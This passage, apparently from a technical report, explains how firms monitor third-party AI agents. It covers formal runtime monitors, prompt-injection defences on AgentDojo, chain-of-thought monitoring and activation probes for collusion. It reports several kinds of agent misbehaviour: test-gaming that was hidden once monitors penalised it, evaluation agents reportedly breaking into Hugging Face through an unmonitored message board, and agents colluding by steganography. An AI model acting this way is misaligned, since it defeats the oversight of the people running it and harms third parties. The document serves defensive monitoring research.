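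Faults that last longer are easier to detect, because the mismatches then come in clusters. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that the probabilities of all possible runs of three consecutive observations determine the whole model if the number of states is known and certain other conditions hold. With two states, those conditions are that the chance of a fault at the next reply depends on whether there is one now, and that a faulty agent mismatches at a different rate from a sound one. The firm's original model meets both conditions.

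Even then, the observations don't determine which state is which. *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) points out that a model's d states can be named in d! ways, all of which describe the same observations. Six states can be named in 720 ways, and the firm has to decide for itself which state to call "faulty".

Adding a third state, such as "bargaining hard", makes matters worse. With more than two states, Gassiat and colleagues require that no state's observation probabilities be a weighted combination of the others'. If the monitor records only matches and mismatches, a third state always fails this condition. The firm then needs longer runs of observations. Under the assumptions of *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014), a model with K states is determined by the probabilities of all runs of length

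(2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1.

For three states, this is 36 replies. There are about 69 billion possible runs of 36 matches and mismatches, so the firm would never see most of them. The model links the runs, so the firm wouldn't have to estimate each one separately, but small errors in the data could still change the result a lot.

*The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) confirms this trade-off for models whose observations are sets of linked yes-or-no values. For k states, it gives a length of 2k + 1 observations under stronger assumptions, including that the hidden process has settled into a steady pattern, and the same long formula under weaker ones. For three states, the lengths are 7 and 36 observations.

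Other theorems allow exceptions. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) deals with generic identifiability, which means that the observations determine almost every model in a family. Someone choosing the probabilities at random would practically never pick an exception, but suppliers don't design agents at random. Every model in the table above was an exception, and so was the fault that affected only delivery dates, because it left the mismatch rate at exactly 0.1.

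To catch that fault, the firm needed a monitor that recorded delivery dates, not a second one that compared prices. Tune and colleagues also find a significant advantage in using observers that see different aspects of the same hidden state.

### Goals and competence

Suppose the firm somehow learned exactly what the pricing agent would do in every possible situation. It would still not know what the agent was trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and so represents the agent's goals. The planner p turns these goals into conduct, and represents the agent's competence, including its systematic mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the agent does in each situation:

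p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy, π. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces π, since the planner could ignore the reward function and follow π regardless. The paper is about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, but this part of the argument holds for any agent.

The refusal at 15:41 fits several combinations of goals and competence. The pricing agent might be pursuing profit competently, having noticed that the firm was in a hurry. It might be trying to keep its promises but failing because it reads from a stale price list. It might even be trying to make the supplier lose money and be consistently wrong about how to do it. The last combination seems absurd, but it illustrates how reversing both an agent's goals and its planner leaves its behaviour unchanged.

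Observing the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. In an older problem, the observer knows that the agent acts perfectly on its goals, but its behaviour in one environment may fit several sets of goals. Observing it in more environments helps there, but may not help when its competence is also unknown.

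Simplicity does not exclude the stranger pairings of a planner with a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pairing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every pairing that fits the agent's behaviour yields its policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Suppose a planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Anyone who has the policy can describe this pairing with a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the simplest possible, although it explains nothing. Reversing both parts of a sensible pairing also takes very little code, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a goal from its opposite.

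The argument relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and nobody has an exact definition of a reasonable language. The further claim, that sensible explanations are more complex than the empty ones, is a conjecture, and the reasons for it concern people. For example, a sensible account of a human shopper would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what the shopper will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A pricing agent might have a much shorter explanation, perhaps a formula with two or three terms, but the reversed version of that formula would be just as short.

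Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the goals or the planner that cannot be derived from observation. People make these assumptions all the time, and they often agree when they judge one another's motives. The firm makes one when it assumes that a supplier's agent aims to make money and can do basic arithmetic. That assumption is reasonable, but the firm learned it from dealing with businesses, not from the trace.

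As long as the agent stays the same, the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, because every pairing produces the same conduct. It matters when something changes, such as when the supplier upgrades to a more capable model. An agent that was trying to keep its promises will then probably keep more of them, and one that was after profit may get better at spotting customers in a hurry.

### Knowing how the agent was built

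The replies that work all rely on information from outside the trace, such as a limit on the number of states or an assumption about goals. Some of this information can come from knowing how the agent was built. Suppose the firm knows that the supplier restarts the pricing agent for each order, with no memory of earlier ones. The agent then begins every order in the same state, so it can't be counting orders, and 300 clean orders become much better evidence.

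The firm must look at the agent's inputs. If the firm's messages to the agent carry consecutive order numbers, an agent without any memory can still change its behaviour at order 1,001, because the number is in the message. The date or a query to the supplier's sales database could have the same effect. The firm can use random order numbers, but it has no control over the database.

Construction details are less informative when the agent runs on a language model. The firm can use a pricing formula to work out what an agent will charge, but it can learn much less from the name of the underlying model, because engineers can't yet work out from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. What the firm knows about the supplier's agent also probably comes from the supplier's own statements.

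### Why rule checking survives

The three questions the firm might ask at 15:41 were whether the pricing agent broke a rule, what state it was in and why it acted as it did. The results affect them differently:

| Result | Did it break a rule? | What state is it in? | Why did it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger machine fits the same trace | Verdict stands | Open unless something limits the number of states | Open |
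| An experiment changes the state | Verdict stands | Earlier state may be lost | Open if the cause lay in the earlier state |
| Equivalent hidden Markov models | Verdict stands if the trace is complete | Depends on the chosen model | Open |
| Goals and competence | Verdict stands | Goals open, other contents unaffected | Open |
| Different conduct under test | Verdict stands, but may not carry over from tests to real orders | Estimates may not carry over | Open if the test itself may be the cause |

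Every machine in Moore's construction reproduces the trace exactly. So do all the pairings of goals and competence that fit the agent's policy, and equivalent hidden Markov models give the trace the same probability. These explanations differ about the agent's internal state, but a rule about external behaviour refers only to the trace. For example, the refusal at 15:41 broke the rule that quotes are binding for their stated period, regardless of how many internal states the agent has.

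A rule-checker's verdict covers only what has already happened. It would have correctly passed the counting agent's first 1,000 orders and raised the alarm at order 1,001. It cannot check rules about the agent's internal state or rules that no finite trace can decide. If a monitor fills gaps in its trace with a hidden Markov model, that model's ambiguity also affects its verdicts.

The firm can sometimes replace a rule about motives with one about conduct. For example, it can't check whether an agent follows the rule "do not take advantage of customers in a hurry", because this depends on why the agent raised its price. The firm could instead use the rule "do not charge more than 3% above the published list", which it can check and which limits what a hurried customer can lose whatever the agent's reasons are.

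## How are language-model agents from different vendors monitored together?

A monitor can apply a rule such as "do not charge more than 3% above the published list" to any agent if it has a record of the agent's actions. When agents belong to different companies, that record consists mostly of the messages the agents send each other, and many companies now support a common standard for these messages.

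### The A2A protocol

The pump firm's ordering agent and the supplier's pricing agent could communicate over A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google released in April 2025. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents that cooperate without access to each other's "internal state, memory, or tools". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the version current in August 2026, which the project froze in March. Many technical details changed between these versions, but the agents still have no access to each other's internals.

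The protocol has four main kinds of object:

- An agent card is a file in which a company lists its agent's skills, its address and how to log in.
- A message carries text, files or structured data from one side to the other.
- A task is a piece of work with its own ID, state and history.
- An artifact is something a task produces, such as an order confirmation.

A task begins as "submitted" and then becomes "working". It can pause as "input required" or "authentication required", and it ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". (A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder.)

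These states describe the task, and the pricing agent declares them itself. It could declare a task "working" when nothing is happening at the supplier, and "completed" doesn't prove that anyone has packed the valves. A declared state is therefore a report by the agent, like the debts and credits that agents reported to the supervisor in Dimuro and colleagues' work.

During an order, the firm sees the pricing agent's card, its messages to the firm, the states it declares, the artifacts it returns and any error codes. The firm doesn't see how the agent does the work or whether it has passed part of the work to another company. For its own ordering agent, the firm has the same A2A record and its own logs of everything the agent does.

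Even the A2A record can have gaps. The firm can ask for a task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or have the supplier send notifications. If it asks once a minute, it can miss a state that lasts ten seconds. According to Ghumare, the firm should expect duplicate notifications. A repeated confirmation would break the rule that allows one "agreed" event per order, so the monitor has to discard duplicates before checking that rule. The pricing agent can also answer a simple request with a single message instead of a task, which leaves no states to follow.

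Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that hiding agents' internals lets companies cooperate while keeping their designs private, but makes it harder to debug a failure, verify behaviour or decide who is liable. They expect companies to need more detailed records than A2A guarantees.

### One order in a shared event stream

The firm's monitor needs A2A messages and the firm's internal events in one format. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a program that puts them in a common format. It has adapters for A2A, LangGraph (a framework for building agents) and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools). Each adapter converts what it observes into events with an identifier, source, kind, time and data.

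With such a program, the firm could record its order for 500 valves like this:

| Time | Event | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 15:48 | Ordering agent looks up the firm's valve stock | Hold the request |
| 15:50 | Ordering agent accepts €44 | Hold the message |
| 15:50 | Pricing agent declares the task "submitted" | Record |
| 15:51 | Pricing agent declares it "working" and confirms the order at €44 | Record |
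| 15:58 | Pricing agent declares "input required" and asks for a delivery address | Record |
| 15:59 | Ordering agent sends the address | Hold the message |
| 16:05 | Ordering agent tells the payment service to pay €22,000 | Hold the request |
| 16:06 | Pricing agent declares the task "completed" and returns an order confirmation | Record |

The stream covers both agents, but the monitor can prevent only the ordering agent's actions. It can hold that agent's requests because they pass through the firm's software on their way out. By the time the firm learns that the pricing agent has declared a new state, the supplier's side has already acted.

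Holding requests also changes how the payment rule should work. Suppose the ordering agent sends the payment instruction again at 16:07 and the monitor refuses it. The firm has paid only once, but the rule's automaton would count the second instruction as a payment and stay in "violated" permanently. If the firm used that verdict to decide what to block, it would refuse every later request for this order.

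Ferrando avoids this by distinguishing attempts from completed effects. The monitor compares each new request with the completed effects, so the order stays in "paid" and the monitor refuses only the extra payment. A separate audit log can still record the attempt.

Each monitor receives only the fields it needs. A monitor for the payment rule needs order numbers and event types, while one that looks for confidential text needs the messages themselves. In Ferrando's main test, one monitor checked that an agent had a recent approval and a recent backup before it repaired a system. The other checked the destination and content of the agent's reports. The test included 34 requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe ones.

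This shows that monitors of different designs can control one workflow, but Ferrando scripted the requests, so the counts don't indicate how often a live agent would cause trouble. In a smaller test, the A2A adapter forwarded a permitted message and blocked a forbidden one over a simulated connection, with no remote agent at the other end.

### Policy rules over event graphs

A chronological list of events doesn't show which events influenced which. The ordering agent's 15:59 message answered the supplier's question, but it might also have drawn on a confidential file the agent read that morning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records possible influences in an event graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that may depend on it. FORGE checks each proposed action against the graph before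 the action takes effect.

The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which rules can build on one another. One of the paper's rules reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along dependencies, so anything that depends on a tainted message is tainted too, however many steps or agents lie between them.

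Suppose the pricing agent asks for the firm's budget along with the delivery address, and the ordering agent opens the budget file to answer. The ordering agent's reply depends on the supplier's message, which is untrusted, and on the file, which is sensitive, so FORGE blocks the reply. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing why the pricing agent asked or why the ordering agent answered.

FORGE can also block harmless messages, because it assumes that whatever a language model writes depends on everything in the conversation it was given. If the ordering agent had opened the budget file earlier for another purpose, even a reply containing only the delivery address would carry both labels. This assumption can add extra arrows that cause unnecessary refusals, but a missing arrow can let a forbidden action through.

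Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of five agents that look up drug safety information. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before using a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With it, they made none in another 15 and still reached the correct answer every time. The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

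The cost was higher on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in which the data an agent reads may contain hostile instructions. All four set-ups in this table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results:

| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Filter that limits the available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
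| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checking where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two FORGE policies stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the policy that examined individual details. This was still about a quarter fewer than with no monitoring. A firm could reasonably prefer the tool filter for work where a successful attack would do little damage.

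FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never takes effect if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate. It treats every agent as a black box and makes no assumptions about how the agent reasons. But it records events by inserting code where agents call their models and tools, and the pump firm can't insert code into an agent that runs at the supplier. FORGE could control what the firm sends to the pricing agent and treat the replies as untrusted input, but it would have no graph of what happened between a message and its reply.

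### Finished agents on the firm's own machines

The firm can see more of what a third-party agent does if it runs the agent itself. Suppose it licenses an invoice-processing agent whose code it can't inspect or change. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs such an agent inside a virtual machine and places the monitor at the machine's boundary. Whether the agent uses a tool or writes its own script, its actions reach the monitor as file operations or network requests.

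The monitor can release an operation, refuse it or postpone the decision. For example, the invoice agent might read an email that gives new bank details for a supplier and try to save them in the firm's accounts. The firm's policy treats email as untrusted, but suppliers do change banks, so the monitor postpones the decision. It lets the agent save the details to a private copy of the accounts and carry on working. A language model or a person later reviews what the agent did next and decides whether to update the real accounts.

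On AgentDojo, this method reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the monitored agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, compared with 82.7% for an unmonitored agent. When the monitor refused everything the policy didn't settle, rather than postponing the decision, the agent completed only 42.7%, so most of the benefit for ordinary work came from postponing decisions.

The model or person who decides can make mistakes. Those mistakes don't affect the guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine before the monitor releases it, but the guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way out.

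The firm could put its own ordering agent in the same kind of virtual machine. One interface would then serve both agents, and the monitor could apply the same rules to their files and network requests. The firm could still read the ordering agent's prompts and memory separately.

### Role contracts

Some rules concern an agent's job more than any single action. A pricing agent may quote prices, but it shouldn't approve the firm's payments, even if its message is polite and its figures are correct. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) gives each agent in a team a role contract that states what the agent must and may not do. A controller checks every message before the other agents see it, so the controller doesn't need access to the agent that wrote it.

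The controller first converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. Each role corresponds to a region of the same space. The controller then calculates a score with four parts:

E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

D_out measures how far the message lies outside the agent's own role, and D_leak how far it extends into other agents' roles. D_ling measures speech acts the role doesn't permit, such as giving an order when the agent may only answer questions. D_logic counts broken contract clauses. The four weights determine how much each part matters.

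In a pilot study with weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, messages that people would recognise as out of role scored 1.47 on average, compared with 0.36 for the rest. If a message goes beyond the agent's role, the controller has a language model rewrite it and then checks the new version.

Maliha and colleagues compared this controller with seven alternatives. The hardest setting was a team of 12 agents built on at least five families of language model. On a test of office workflows, the team completed 76.4% of the tasks with the controller and 66.8% with the best alternative, which fixed the order in which agents spoke. With role prompts alone, it completed 59.2%. With the controller, 93.5% of messages were judged to fit their author's role, compared with 78.2% with the best alternative.

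The average score E also fell, from 0.29 to 0.11, but this is weaker evidence than task completion because the controller uses E to decide what to correct. However, none of the seven alternatives rewrote messages before other agents saw them, so part of the improvement could have come from giving agents a second draft.

The pump firm could use a role contract to screen the pricing agent's messages before its ordering agent reads them, but it would have to be careful about rewriting them. If the controller changed "we can deliver on Friday if you pay today" to "we can deliver on Friday", the ordering agent would rely on a promise the supplier never made. For quotes and other commitments, it would be safer to reject the message and ask the supplier for a new one.

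### What recorded traces leave out

Even an exact rule works only if it is applied to the right events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying formal rules to recorded runs of language-model agents. One collection of runs came from AgentDojo. Another, STAC, contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks ordinary but the chain ends in harm.

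The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which required an approval before a certain kind of risky action. The rule for destructive actions reads:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

Here □ means "always" and ⧫ means "at some earlier time". MonPoly, an existing runtime-verification program, checked the traces against the rules. It flagged the harmful step in 71.8% of the STAC chains. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs with no attack.

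Those detection rates are weak evidence about the value of formal rules, because the traces hardly ever recorded an approval. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained one, and only six of the STAC chains did. The rule "no destructive action without approval" therefore amounted to "no destructive action", and a list of suspicious verbs would have given the same verdicts.

The pump firm's monitor has the same problem when a manager agrees a price over the phone, and a more sophisticated rule language wouldn't help.

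The formal rules did better when the traces contained relevant history. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful attacks and raised an alarm on 44.0% of the harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to someone who hadn't appeared in the account's earlier records caught 70.0% of the attacks and lowered the false alarm rate to 24.0%.

Because that comparison had only 25 harmless runs, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo's records. The specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, which is much stronger evidence that the history helped.

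Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal checking depends as much on what a trace records as on what the rule language can express. They recommend recording 12 fields for each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, its object, the recipient, the source, an approval ID, a session ID, the state before and after, and the trust domain.

An approval field helps only if people have a chance to approve the agent's actions. In AgentDojo, the agent gets one instruction at the start and then works alone, so nobody could have approved a later step. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, users and agents talk back and forth. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. To expect approvals in its log, the pump firm would have to make its ordering agent stop and ask for them.

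### Violations spread over several agents

A monitor can have a complete record of one agent and still miss a violation that involves two. Suppose a firm limits spending on valves to €30,000 a day. Its ordering agent buys 500 valves for €22,000, and on the same day a maintenance contractor's agent buys 200 more for €8,800 on the firm's account. The total of €30,800 exceeds the limit, but a separate monitor for each agent reports nothing because neither purchase exceeds it alone.

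Better rules for the separate monitors can't solve this. Let τ be everything that happened, obs(τ) the part a monitor sees and b(τ) the correct answer. Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the correct answer only if, for any two possible histories τ and τ′:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

The correct answer depends on whether the contractor's agent bought anything that day, but the ordering agent's trace is the same either way. A monitor that observes only the ordering agent therefore cannot be right in both cases.

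The firm could give each agent its own limit of €15,000. If both stay within it, their total can't exceed €30,000. But the ordering agent could then never make its €22,000 purchase, even on days when the contractor buys nothing. Separate limits prevent the joint violation, but they also block many purchases that the original rule allows.

A shared monitor can apply the original limit because it adds up both agents' purchases, but it must handle their requests one at a time. If both agents ask at 15:50 and the monitor checks both requests before recording either, its total for the firm is still zero, so it approves both. Ferrando notes that checking a request and releasing it must be a single step that no other request can interrupt.

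A second test of AgenticRV shows what happens when the monitor receives only part of the record. The rule required approval for each incident report before an agent sent it. The approvals occurred in LangGraph and the agent sent the reports through MCP, so neither source alone had the whole story. Six of the eight reports were unsafe:

| What the monitors received | Unsafe reports released | Safe reports blocked |
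|---|---|---|
| Events from both sources, sorted by incident | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Events from both sources, without incident labels | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Events from MCP only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Without the labels, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report another. The pump firm likewise needs order numbers or task IDs in its shared stream, or the supplier's confirmation of one order could appear to justify payment for another.

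Harm can also build up gradually within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups that read transcripts without access to the model's internals. Some of the test conversations were harmful projects made up of requests that each looked harmless. Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave a randomly chosen conversation of this kind a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time.

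All the set-ups were poor at identifying when the harm occurred, which they had to do after the agent's first harmful step and before the project was finished. A monitor that detects a joint violation only afterwards can support an investigation, but it can't stop the purchase that takes the firm over its limit.

### Verdicts that carry their provenance

When several monitors contribute to one decision, the operator needs to know which of them caused a refusal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes this information in the verdict. The system has one monitor for locations, one for the order and timing of events, and one for the meaning of text.

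An agent that plans medical evacuations illustrates the need for all three monitors. An aircraft with a medical marking may cross the front line, but not while carrying ammunition. One monitor tracks the aircraft's location, another checks that it still has the marking, and the third finds the ammunition mentioned in a written note. No single monitor has enough information to refuse the flight.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, ordered from best to worst:

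satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

A "presumably" verdict comes from a fallible judgement, such as a guess about what a text means, rather than an exact check. The combined verdict is the worst of the three. The system also lists the monitors that determined it and any that established that the rule applied. In the evacuation example, the location monitor establishes that the rule applies, and the other two detect the violation.

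The researchers wrote nine harmful and nine harmless scenarios for the evacuation agent. Each monitor alone missed seven harmful scenarios, and the best pair missed three. All three together missed one if the system refused only definite violations, and none if it also refused presumed ones. Neither setting blocked a harmless scenario. The researchers designed the scenarios around their own rules, so the monitors would probably do worse on violations the researchers hadn't anticipated.

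They also ran 400 simulated missions with a simple planning program that didn't know the rules. The program broke a rule in 77% of the missions without the monitors and in none with them, but its completed deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. It missed deliveries because it abandoned missions in which it could reach no permitted destination.

The pump firm could use provenance to show how much a verdict depends on agents it can't see into. A verdict of "violated" might rest entirely on the firm's own payment log, while "presumably violated" might rest on a hidden Markov model's estimate that the pricing agent is faulty. The supervisor in Dimuro and colleagues' work discarded this distinction by treating its most probable estimate like a direct reading. Knowing the provenance, the firm could block a payment in the first case and ask a person to look at it in the second.

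### When the firm controls only some of the agents

The firm sees a message if one of its own agents or services sends or receives it. In the valve order, several companies might be involved:

| Exchange | What the firm sees | What the firm can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent and the firm's payment service | Everything | Any payment |
| Ordering agent and pricing agent | All messages, but not the reasons for the replies | Its own messages |
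| Contractor's agent and pricing agent | Nothing until a bill or delivery reaches the firm | Payment, if it goes through the firm |
| Pricing agent and a carrier's agent | Only the delivery, or the lack of one | Nothing |

The firm can still enforce some joint rules by placing the monitor at a service that every agent must use. If the contractor's agent pays through the firm's payment service, a monitor there can check both purchases and refuse the one that takes the total over €30,000. This requires neither access to the agents nor the contractor's cooperation. But it limits only payments, and the contractor's agent may already have committed the firm to buy the valves. To limit commitments as well, the firm could agree with the supplier that no order on the firm's account is valid until the firm's system confirms it.

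The firm also can't track what the pricing agent does with its information. If the firm sends a confidential pump design to get a quote, the agent might keep the design for later or pass it to the carrier. The firm's event graph has no arrows inside the pricing agent, so to be safe the firm has to assume that every later reply may depend on the design. Soon it would have to treat almost everything from the supplier as confidential. It would be simpler to apply the rule earlier and hold the design back until someone has approved sending it.

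The supplier could fill some of the gaps by sharing its own events. A2A's task IDs would help match the two companies' records, but they wouldn't establish the exact order of events on computers whose clocks disagree. For example, if a rule requires payment before the supplier calls the carrier, and the supplier's record shows the call at 16:04 while the firm's bank shows the payment clearing at 16:05, a two-minute clock error could reverse the result of the check. The firm would also need a reason to trust the supplier's record, such as a signature that prevents the supplier from changing it later, and even a signed record could be incomplete.

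## How much does seeing inside an agent add?

The firm's payment rule and spending limit don't use the ordering agent's reasoning text or activations. One way to judge whether access to these is worth the expense is to compare how much monitors with and without it catch at the same false alarm rate.

### Chain of thought against actions alone

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares monitoring an agent with and without access to its chain of thought. The agent was a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks, and it had found ways to pass the tests without solving the tasks. A weaker language model, acting as the monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. An odd change to a program can be a mistake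 or a trick, and the agent's reasoning often made explicit which it was.

The researchers then penalised the agent during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The monitor had the same access as before, but the agent's reasoning now revealed much less about the cheating.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI study from 2025, used a wider range of tests. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict facts about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can read. Monitors that could read the chain of thought generally did better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

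The 95% therefore comes from one model on one kind of task, and the pump firm can't assume it holds for the model behind its ordering agent. The firm could test this by planting known violations in copies of the agent's logs and checking how many the monitor finds with and without the reasoning text. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

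An intrusion in July 2026 shows what reasoning text can add after the fact. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could observe what the intruders did on its own systems, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation that was meant to be isolated.

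*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unmonitored message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Activity on Hugging Face's systems could hardly have revealed the size of this group.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. From what the agents had written, METR inferred that they seemed to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. An intruder with either motive might have broken into the same systems, so investigators probably could not have determined the motive from the victim's records.

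An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions, so a stronger test would be to rerun the agents with a full explanation of the scorer and see whether they still attacked.

The case also shows that access helps little if nobody uses it in time. OpenAI was running the agents but did not identify them until a week after the attack had ended.

### How a probe is trained

If an agent leaves its intentions out of its reasoning, a monitor may still find traces of them in the activations. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, train probes to detect collusion, in which several agents coordinate to bring about a harmful outcome. Their method has four steps:

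1. They run groups of agents on a task after secretly instructing some of the agents to collude.
2. At the end of an agent's public message, they record its activations at a middle layer of the model. They rescale each number so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight. It chooses the weights so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.
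4. They scale the list of weights to length one and call it d. If z is the list of rescaled activations from a new agent, its score is s = z · d, the weighted sum.

A high score means that the activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data. How they resemble them matters a great deal, but the score doesn't show this.

### Combining scores from several agents

Collusion involves at least two agents, so the monitor has to combine several scores into one judgement about the group. Rose and colleagues' main experiments use four agents, two of which collude. Suppose the four agents' scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4.

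The simplest method, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score, 2.1. Another method, the Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

S = ½(2.1 + 1.7) − ½(0.2 − 0.4) = 2.0

The methods give different results when something else raises every score, such as a group-wide discussion of a fraud case. With scores of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, Peak Suspicion is still 2.1, but the Deception Split falls to 0.2.

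The Deception Split also has a statistical justification. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and collusion raises the scores of two agents by the same unknown amount. For each pair of agents, the monitor can calculate how much more probable the scores are if that pair colludes than if nobody does. The largest of these ratios, Λ, belongs to the two highest scorers, and its logarithm is S²/2σ², where S is the split. With σ = 1, a split of 2.0 makes the scores about 7.4 times as probable with collusion as without it, while a split of 0.2 makes them about equally probable either way.

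Three other methods use more of the data. The Asymmetry Probe is a small classifier that uses the average and spread of the scores along with the split. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activations into one list and trains a second classifier on it. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

Nobody has found a test that is best in every case, and Rose and colleagues think there probably isn't one. The best choice depends on how many agents collude and how much collusion shifts each score, and an operator knows neither in advance.

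### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues compare the methods on NARCBench, a benchmark with three parts:

- **Core** has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients receives a liver. In collusion runs, two members have instructions to push the worse option and can talk in private. The researchers kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and showed signs of coordination, along with 50 honest runs.
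- **Transfer** has 36 collusion runs and 36 honest runs in other kinds of work, such as code review and stock analysis.
- **Stego** is a card game in which two players hide their coordination from anyone who reads the transcript. It has 20 collusion runs and 20 honest ones.

They trained the probes on Core alone. For the tests on Core, they left out one subject area at a time and tested on that area. The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Each cell shows the range over the five methods:

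| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The upper ends of these ranges overstate the probes' performance, because picking the best method requires knowing the answers. For Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment was perfect on Stego but no better than guessing on Transfer. GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion runs in only three of the six kinds of Transfer task.

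Stego provides the clearest comparison with monitors that have no internal access. Claude models that read the transcripts couldn't tell collusion runs from honest ones without examples of this kind of signalling. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs.

An operator also needs to know how many false alarms to expect. With Llama-3.1-70B on Transfer, the best method caught 38% of the collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. There are only 36 honest runs, so one false alarm would be a rate of nearly 3%, and the threshold has to be set so that there are none. By the same calculation as for the firm's 300 clean orders, a monitor that raises no false alarms in 36 honest runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 8%.

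Colluders were harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the best AUROC for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.64 on Transfer, but stayed almost perfect on Stego.

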